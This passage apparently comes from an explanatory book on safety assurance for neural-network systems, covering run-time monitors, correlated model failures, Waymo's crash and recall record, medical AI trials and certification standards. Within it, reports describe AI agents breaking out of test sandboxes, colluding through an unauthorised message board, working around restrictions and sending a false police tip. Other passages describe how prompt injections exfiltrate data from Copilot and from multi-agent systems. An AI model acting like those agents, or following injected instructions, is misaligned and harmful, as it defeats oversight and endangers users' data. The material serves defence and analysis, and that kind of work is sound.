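In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a method that works equally well when the main controller is a neural network.

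One version of the method is the Simplex design, which pairs a complex controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts whether the backup could still bring the vehicle to a safe state after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over.

The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. At 25 metres from a wall, the car in the earlier braking example, which needs 29 metres to stop, has hit nothing, but a collision is already unavoidable. In general, a car at speed v, with braking a and a delay t before the brakes act, can stop within a distance d only if

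vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

At 20 metres per second, a half-second delay adds 10 metres, so the backup has to take over at least 39 metres from the wall.

The backup also needs a state in which the vehicle can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a ground vehicle at rest, an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. In Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (September 2026), Christian Agrell, who leads the AI research programme at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, argued for the same approach on autonomous ships. If a ship misreads its surroundings and chooses a dangerous course, other parts of the system should detect the error and intervene. Agrell points out that autonomous and remotely operated ships already have to be able to enter a safe state when important functions fail.

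A Simplex guarantee does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can use a network of any size and retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. This avoids most of the difficulties of verifying networks directly. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the method is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vehicle and accurate data about its state. The F-16 system needed the aircraft's position and motion and the location of the ground. A car's monitor also needs the locations of pedestrians, which often only a neural network can supply. If the network misses a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same network, the monitor will treat the road as clear. The National Academies similarly caution that added safeguards may not fully make up for a learned component's recognition errors.

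Simplex therefore protects better against bad decisions than against bad perception. Radar or lidar can partly compensate, because a monitor can use them to detect a solid object and brake without recognising it as a pedestrian.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails on about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on another million.

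Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had not copied from each other, and programs from both universities shared the same faults. For example, more than one student remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so people working separately still make the same mistakes.

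*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which the task called for.

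Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first average, and one bad program is easy to outvote. Without that program, the single-program average would be about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two members were wrong on the same inputs.

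*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30 percent when one model wrote all the programs.

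Engineers therefore can't simply multiply failure rates, and the overlap is hard to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the level of reliability life-critical software needs.

In the driving example, the network misses an event once in 100,000 hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than a tenth of those events, testers would need to see it catch 29 in a row, which takes 2.9 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving around the clock could do that in four months. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require the monitor to miss fewer than one in 10,000, and showing that would take the same fleet more than 340 years. Testing with staged and simulated events is much faster, but it covers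 only the common causes that somebody thought of.

### Language models that check each other

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independent information such a panel provides. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

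Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1 percent), when we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

Larger panels of models can also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong. No voting or selection scheme that returns one of the models' answers could therefore score above 94.8 percent on this set. The average correlation between pairs of models would have predicted only about seven such problems, so studying models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail at once.

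A vote among models can even do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model scored 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Perhaps the questions they still get wrong are hard for every model.

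Choosing models from different developers helps a little. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, using models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, because about half of the overlap occurs by chance at error rates this high.

Correlation matters far more when errors are rare. Two checkers that each missed one case in 1,000, and whose errors had a correlation of 0.26, would fail together about 260 times as often as independent ones. Nobody knows whether the correlation stays that high as errors become rarer, but a safety engineer can't assume it disappears.

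An attack can also be a common cause of failure, because adversarial images and prompt injections often work on more than one model. If a monitor were as vulnerable to transferred attacks as the models in Gray Swan's competition, it could miss 44 percent or more of the attacks that defeat the main model, compared with 1 percent in the budget. An attacker who designed inputs to fool both models would probably succeed even more often.

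### Permissions for AI agents

Classifiers that screen an agent's inputs may share its weaknesses, but rules in ordinary code do not. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025, uses such rules to protect agents from prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting starts at 3pm.

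1. A language model called the planner reads the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message. It never sees the contents of the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores what they return in variables that the planner can't read.
3. A second language model, in quarantine, reads the channel and returns only an email address. It has no access to tools.
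4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who is allowed to read it. A value calculated from untrusted data is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies written in code, and either allows or blocks the call.

If someone posts "forward all files to this address" in the channel, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it cannot add a step to the program. The attacker can still post a false address for Bob, and the program would then send the message to the wrong person unless a policy blocks recipients whose addresses come from untrusted text. Separating the two models protects only the sequence of actions, so the system also needs labels and policies to protect the data used in them.

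*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a theorem that applies to designs of this kind: changing data that the system labels as untrusted cannot affect any value that the system treats as trusted. The theorem holds however easily an attacker can fool the language model, but it does not guarantee that people have chosen the right labels and policies.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 35 goals for an attacker who plants instructions in the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. They then adapted the benchmark to systems in which one agent delegates work to others.

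Without CaMeL, attacks on these systems succeeded an average of 12.9 percent of the time across five language models. Using CaMeL on every agent cut this to 0.2 percent. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. These tests used no security policies, so the improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

The remaining attacks exploited the messages between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The agent in charge copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker, even though each agent was secure by itself.

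Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. None of the 949 attempts against each model succeeded, though the true success rate for these attacks could still be as high as 0.4 percent. The benchmark's attacks were also fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. For such a model, CaMeL's main advantage is its guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

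On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, however, CaMeL lowered agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. One reason for the drop is that the planner has to write code to handle data it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the data and adapt.

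Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each action only when the program reaches it. An agent responding to a cyberattack might do a long analysis before CaMeL blocks its last step for lack of approval. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and checks rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval" before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the program. Because the diagram simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

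Such restrictions may still be necessary as models improve. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret by emailing an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. Willison, who proposed separating the planner from a quarantined model in 2023, still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Even if the attempts were independent and equally skilled, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of one in 2,000.

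### When the network's judgement is the product

CaMeL treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't stop a user from misusing the agent. It also can't ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true. An attacker who plants false claims in a report can distort the summary the user receives without causing any forbidden action. Untrusted text can also influence which of a program's existing branches runs, such as whether it approves or rejects an application.

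Policies can't always compensate for an undependable network. When a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the amount and account number have to come from the invoice. The policy must either let the agent rely on the invoice or require a person to confirm the payment, and a person who has to confirm every payment saves little time.

Safeguards work well when some simple action is safe, such as turning a signal red, or when the harmful actions are easy to list. They also work when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A short program can confirm that a list is in the right order, and the proof assistant Lean can check a proof, no matter how the list or proof was produced.

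Tumour detection has none of these advantages. No simple rule can detect a missed tumour, and "no tumour" is not a safe default. A second network may miss the same tumours, and sending every scan to a doctor would lose most of the benefit of automation. Even stopping a car, which is safe in a car park, can cause a crash on a motorway. Without an independent check or a safe fallback, the system fails as often as the network does. In the driving example, that means one failure in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the rate with an independent monitor.

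## What the records of deployed systems show

A system in everyday use meets conditions that no tester thought of, so its record is valuable evidence of reliability. But the failures that matter most are rare, and measuring how often they happen takes an enormous amount of use.

### What a spotless record proves

Suppose a system has run for n hours without a failure. If its true failure rate were p per hour, the chance of such a run would be about e^(−np). That chance drops below 5 percent once np exceeds 3.0, so with 95 percent confidence

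p < 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. If one occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that reliability growth models, a more elaborate statistical approach, also need an infeasible amount of testing. These models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers fix faults.

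Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that a system with t failure-free hours behind it will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s)

If a system has run for ten years without failing, that record alone gives it only an even chance of getting through the next ten. Greater confidence has to come from other knowledge, such as an analysis of a simple design, and we have little such knowledge about large neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate extreme reliability in systems that depend on complex software.

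Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving non-stop at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven almost that far, covering 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 10.9 million hours. Even with no failures, this record could only show that the failure rate is below one in 3.6 million hours, a limit nearly 280 times looser than one in a billion hours.

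### Waymo's crash record

Road vehicles do not have to meet the aviation limit, and the usual yardstick for them is the human driver. Waymo makes the comparison as follows:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires from operators of automated vehicles. A crash counts regardless of who was at fault.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, leaving out freeways.
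3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32 percent of these to the police.
4. It adjusts the human rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most.

Waymo's figures imply roughly these numbers of crashes over the 271.3 million miles:

| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
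| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance. Waymo had three crashes in the last category, but even if its true rate would normally produce nearly nine, the reduction would still be about 85 percent. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74 percent, and the airbag figures do not include that correction.

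Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. This doesn't affect the airbag figures, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that beats it may still be worse than a careful driver.

The result applies to the whole system, which includes human staff who can advise Waymo's cars on request in confusing situations. A network without that help might do worse.

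### An outside check with a different benchmark

Waymo's own researchers made this comparison, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals and released the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has used a different method to check an earlier part of the record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every crash that operators reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known name.

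By that test, driverless Waymo cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The researchers thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

The two studies agree on the direction of the difference but use very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap. Much of the rest presumably comes from Waymo's adjustment for dense districts, because the IIHS researchers used an average for the whole urban area. The adjustment is reasonable, since city centres are harder to drive in, but it makes the percentage difference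 depend heavily on a model of where people crash.

Without that model, a rough lower estimate of the reduction is 55 percent. Waymo's latest rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the IIHS benchmark of 1.49 for all the cities together. The exact reduction is uncertain, but it is hard to find a fair comparison on ordinary streets in which Waymo does not do much better.

Both studies take the mileage from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash. Relying on Waymo's data may make driverless cars in general look better than they are. Teoh and colleagues recall two programmes that each closed after a single notorious crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise later dragged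 a pedestrian who had landed in its path. Waymo, which has the longest record, has so far avoided such a crash.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding about deaths alone. Its 95 percent figure combines deaths with serious injuries.

The IIHS data suggest that Waymo's cars must drive many more miles before we can tell whether they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record in the study is almost no evidence of a lower rate.

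Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over the full 271.3 million miles, so only a count of zero or one would be clearly better. The comparison includes every crash that involves a Waymo car, and by that measure Waymo's count is no longer zero. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The crash counts, though it would be unfair to blame Waymo for it, because the human figures also include blameless drivers.

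### The same mistake in every car

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and into active roadworks. A month earlier, six others in Phoenix had driven past signs closing a ramp, five of them on the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software in the May events may have failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, and estimated that all of them had the defect.

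These cars share their software, so the same mistake in reading a set of cones can recur across the fleet, whereas a human driver's mistake does not spread to thousands of others. A fleet can drive for months without meeting a particular arrangement of cones, then fail repeatedly in one night. The usual statistics are too optimistic because they treat each failure as independent. Thirteen cars failed on only three dates, so the events are closer to three independent observations than to thirteen.

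Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo began installing a correction on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. The new version recognised roadworks better, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars near them. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The repair did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes two of these incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered roadworks near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard".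 Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere, for the second time that year.

Waymo's second recall of 2026 for closed lanes covered 4,488 cars. At the end of November, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. By then it had repaired a separately recalled defect that made cars move off again after police officers had signalled them to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar error, recalled in December 2025, in which cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off before the bus had finished signalling. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

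These unusual situations are a good example of distribution shift. In most of them, somebody has temporarily overridden the normal rules of the road. The failure to recognise new roadworks after an apparent fix also resembles that of the Go programs that learned to handle one trick and then lost to a variation of it, though the November failure may have had a different cause.

None of this contradicts the crash figures, because Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the freeway incidents and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. But crash figures give poor warning of this kind of fault. They leave out a car that enters roadworks when no one is in its way, although the same mistake a minute later could kill a worker.

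### What an update does to the record

Waymo changed its software in June because the old version was unsafe on freeways. The new version was strictly a different system, so the miles driven by earlier versions are evidence about it only if the change preserved their good behaviour. Engineers cannot easily check this in a neural network. Retraining adjusts many parameters at once, so improving how the network drives near traffic cones might also alter how it responds to cyclists.

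Waymo's crash comparison pools all releases to date, which is a sensible way to measure the fleet's overall effect on safety, as Waymo intends. But pooling could hide a bad release for some time. Suppose a new version is in use for four weeks and the fleet drives four million miles a week. If the version tripled the rate of serious-injury crashes, there would be a 59 percent chance of no such crash in those 16 million miles, and a single one would barely change the pooled figure.

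More frequent updates make the problem worse because each version is driven fewer miles. Freezing the software would allow a longer record, but it would also preserve known defects. Developers therefore have to judge most releases before use, through simulation and other tests, and can use the road record mainly to check whether those judgements were sound. Waymo describes the role of its crash data in much the same way.

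The record is also weaker evidence of how the cars will perform in different surroundings. Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to cities that Waymo enters later. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) are concerned that the cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so hundreds of millions of miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

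### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Medical trials provide cleaner evidence because they can fix the software and the conditions in advance. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not treated in time. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first device allowed to screen for the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. It uses photographs of the eyes to either refer the patient to a specialist or recommend another test in a year.

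*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics and compared the AI system's decisions with those of expert readers, who had more detailed images. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The system detected 173 of them, or 87 percent, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 90 percent.

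The device missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral. As a safety function, it would narrowly miss even SIL 1, which allows one failure in ten demands. With only 198 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 91 percent. It can still be very useful, because the disease usually develops slowly and many people with diabetes never get an eye examination. A second test a year later could catch some of the missed cases, but it would not cut the misses to one in 64, since the same network may overlook the same unusual signs again.

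Conditions in the clinic also affect how often such a system gives a result. In the trial, about 96 percent of patients had images that the device could use. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a study of a similar Google system in Thailand. In its first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21 percent) as too poor to judge. Nurses often had to take the photographs in badly lit rooms. Rejecting unclear images was the safe choice, but it meant that some patients had to travel far to see a specialist they may not have needed.

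The trial supports a failure rate for one version of the device, one type of patient and one way of taking photographs. This is much more informative than a general accuracy score. The trial needed only 900 people because the failure rate was around one in ten rather than one in a million. Nobody in the trial had a reason to fool the device, so the failure rate does not cover deliberate attacks.

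### Conditions that an attacker chooses

A record of ordinary use gives an average failure rate, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs in normal traffic. Suppose that a certain sticker on a road sign always causes a failure, but that something resembling it turns up by chance once in a billion miles. It would add one failure per billion miles to the average, and a fleet that had driven 271.3 million miles would have a 76 percent chance of never having encountered it. An attacker who discovers the sticker can put it on a sign and cause every car that passes to fail, however low the average rate was.

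Driving more miles barely helps, because conditions that rarely occur by chance will rarely appear in the record. A long period without attacks may also mean only that nobody has had a good enough reason to attack. That can change as a system becomes more widely used and gains access to more valuable things.

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco repeatedly immobilised driverless taxis from Waymo and Cruise by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped safely, so crash statistics don't include these incidents, but the protesters put the cars out of service at almost no cost to themselves.

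### Prompt injection in a product

AI agents have no public equivalent of Waymo's mileage records. Reports from real use usually describe single cases, which can establish that a weakness exists outside the laboratory but not how common it is.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a prompt injection weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker only had to email an employee instructions written for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, it could follow those instructions and send confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. The email got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch prompt injections.

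Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The researchers found it before any known criminal did. But every company using the product had been vulnerable to the same attack, and months of trouble-free use had not revealed this. The absence of known victims is limited reassurance, because stealing a file leaves the original in place and its owner may never notice the theft.

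### Agents that left their tests

In several 2026 incidents, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills reached external systems without any attacker directing them to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their environment was real.

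In a larger case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

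These agents had been told to hack, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what an office assistant would do. The cases are better evidence about safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, isolation was supposed to make the models' behaviour harmless, but a single configuration error removed that protection. In OpenAI's, the message board allowed hundreds of agents to take part in one failure, so a risk estimate that treated the agents as independent would have been badly wrong.

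In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions outside hacking tests, on real websites that included some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

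One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The police marked it as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Since a developer can miss its own model's actions for that long, the number of known incidents is only a lower limit on the true number. Comparing companies by this number is also misleading, because a company that searches its logs more thoroughly will find more incidents to report.

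## What assurance regulators and assessors ask for

Before a regulator approves a system, someone has to use test scores, proofs and operating records to judge that particular system. Engineers call this work assurance. Its rules were developed for software that people write line by line, and they are a poor fit for software that a computer learns from examples.

### Tracing every line to a requirement

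DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that aviation authorities accept for software on civil aircraft. It grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). For the strictest levels, a manufacturer works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write high-level requirements, such as "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up".
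2. They refine these into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly.
3. Programmers write the code and record which requirement each part of it implements.
4. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches points to a missing requirement, a missing test or code that should not be there.

A neural network passes the last step almost automatically, which defeats the step's purpose. The program that runs the network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so processing one photograph can run every line of code. Engineers can trace the loop to the requirement "calculate the network's output". But the network's behaviour depends on millions of parameters, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them implements.

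AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by a research group that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, gave this lack of explicitly specified behaviour as one reason machine learning needs a new approach. The group expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be networks that stop learning before they enter service. It also concluded that a simple monitor could keep an aircraft safe if it detects and intercepts bad behaviour quickly enough.

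### Learning assurance in aviation

For neural networks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaces conventional software assurance with "learning assurance", which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training process. Engineers first describe the operational domain in measurable terms, such as height, visibility and the angle of the sun, and write requirements for the network within that domain. They also write requirements for the data and show that the images they collected meet those requirements. They record how they trained the network so others can check the process. Independent reviewers check the data and the test results. Finally, the manufacturer converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

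Showing that the data cover the domain is difficult. Eight conditions with five ranges each give 390,625 combinations. By the 3/n rule, showing an error rate below 1 percent in every combination would take about 300 images for each, or 117 million in total. Engineers can instead cover every pair of ranges, which reduces the number to 700 pairs, but they could then miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and worn markings are all present.

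EASA's 2024 guidance also calls for a quantified limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. No available theorem gives a realistic limit, so a manufacturer can follow the whole process and still lack a convincing one.

The guidance is not binding. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal to turn it into formal specifications and accepted comments until February 2026. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint process standard (ED-324/ARP6983), which was still a draft in late 2026. A manufacturer that wants to put a network into a safety-critical aircraft system therefore has to agree on terms with the authority case by case.

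### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers already had two standards relevant to neural networks. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI components, including how engineers derive safety requirements for them, manage their data and monitor them after sale.

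UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for safety. The manufacturer also has to choose indicators that can be measured once the cars are on the road and would show if part of the argument was wrong.

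Neither document explains in detail how to argue that a trained network is safe. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages are scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. AMLAS also separates the data that developers use to improve a network from the data that verifiers use to judge it.

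| Document | Field | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA learning assurance | Aviation | Guidance from 2024, formal specifications proposed in 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Third edition from 2023, voluntary |
| AMLAS | Any autonomous system | Published method, not a standard |

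### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Consider the network from the driving example, which misses one in 10,000 of the people who step into the road. Suppose that its makers want to use it for emergency braking on town streets in daylight. Their main claim might be that, within this domain, the network detects people reliably enough for the car to meet its safety target. A simplified safety case would divide that claim as follows:

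| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss in 10,000 is good enough | A failure budget shows that the monitor catches most of the remaining misses | Traffic records, tests of the monitor | Partly: nobody can show that the two fail independently at very low rates |
| The data cover the domain | Engineers listed the relevant conditions and collected examples of each | Counts by light, clothing, posture and obstruction | Yes for listed conditions, no for the rest |
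| The network meets the target | It passed a large enough test on new data | About 30,000 events without a miss | Partly: most would have to be staged or simulated |
| It responds to people, not to their surroundings | Changing the background leaves its answer the same | Altered images, maps of the regions that affect the answer | Partly: such checks can miss shortcuts |
| Small disturbances don't change its answer | A proof covers every disturbance within a limit | Certificates from a verification program | No for a full-size detector in realistic weather |
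| The car recognises when it leaves the domain | A novelty detector triggers a fallback | Tests on unfamiliar scenes | Only for the kinds of scene tested |
| An attacker cannot hide a pedestrian | Skilled testers tried and failed | Reports of attacks with patterned clothing and projected light | No: failed attempts don't rule out a better attack |
| The installed version matches the tested one | Both give the same answers | Comparison on the car's own computer | Yes |

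Ordinary engineering evidence exists for the claims about process and average performance. Evidence is weakest for inputs that nobody anticipated and inputs chosen by an attacker. The National Academies list several of the same gaps as open research problems, and call for practical ways to prevent or at least detect a network's reliance on non-causal patterns. Existing explanation tools can help engineers find such patterns, but using them takes a lot of labour. Their committee also found very few public data sets for safety-critical tasks. It wants new ones to divide each task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each.

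Doubt also accumulates over a long argument. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the eight claims, and the doubts are independent, the assessor should be 66 percent confident that all eight are true. If one of those claims warrants only 50 percent confidence, the figure falls to 35 percent.

### Grading security by the attacker's effort

A failure rate cannot support the claim about attackers, but security assessors have another measure. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as passport chips and firewalls, grade resistance by the effort that a successful attack takes. Evaluators look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and give each attack points for five factors:

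| Factor | Range | Points |
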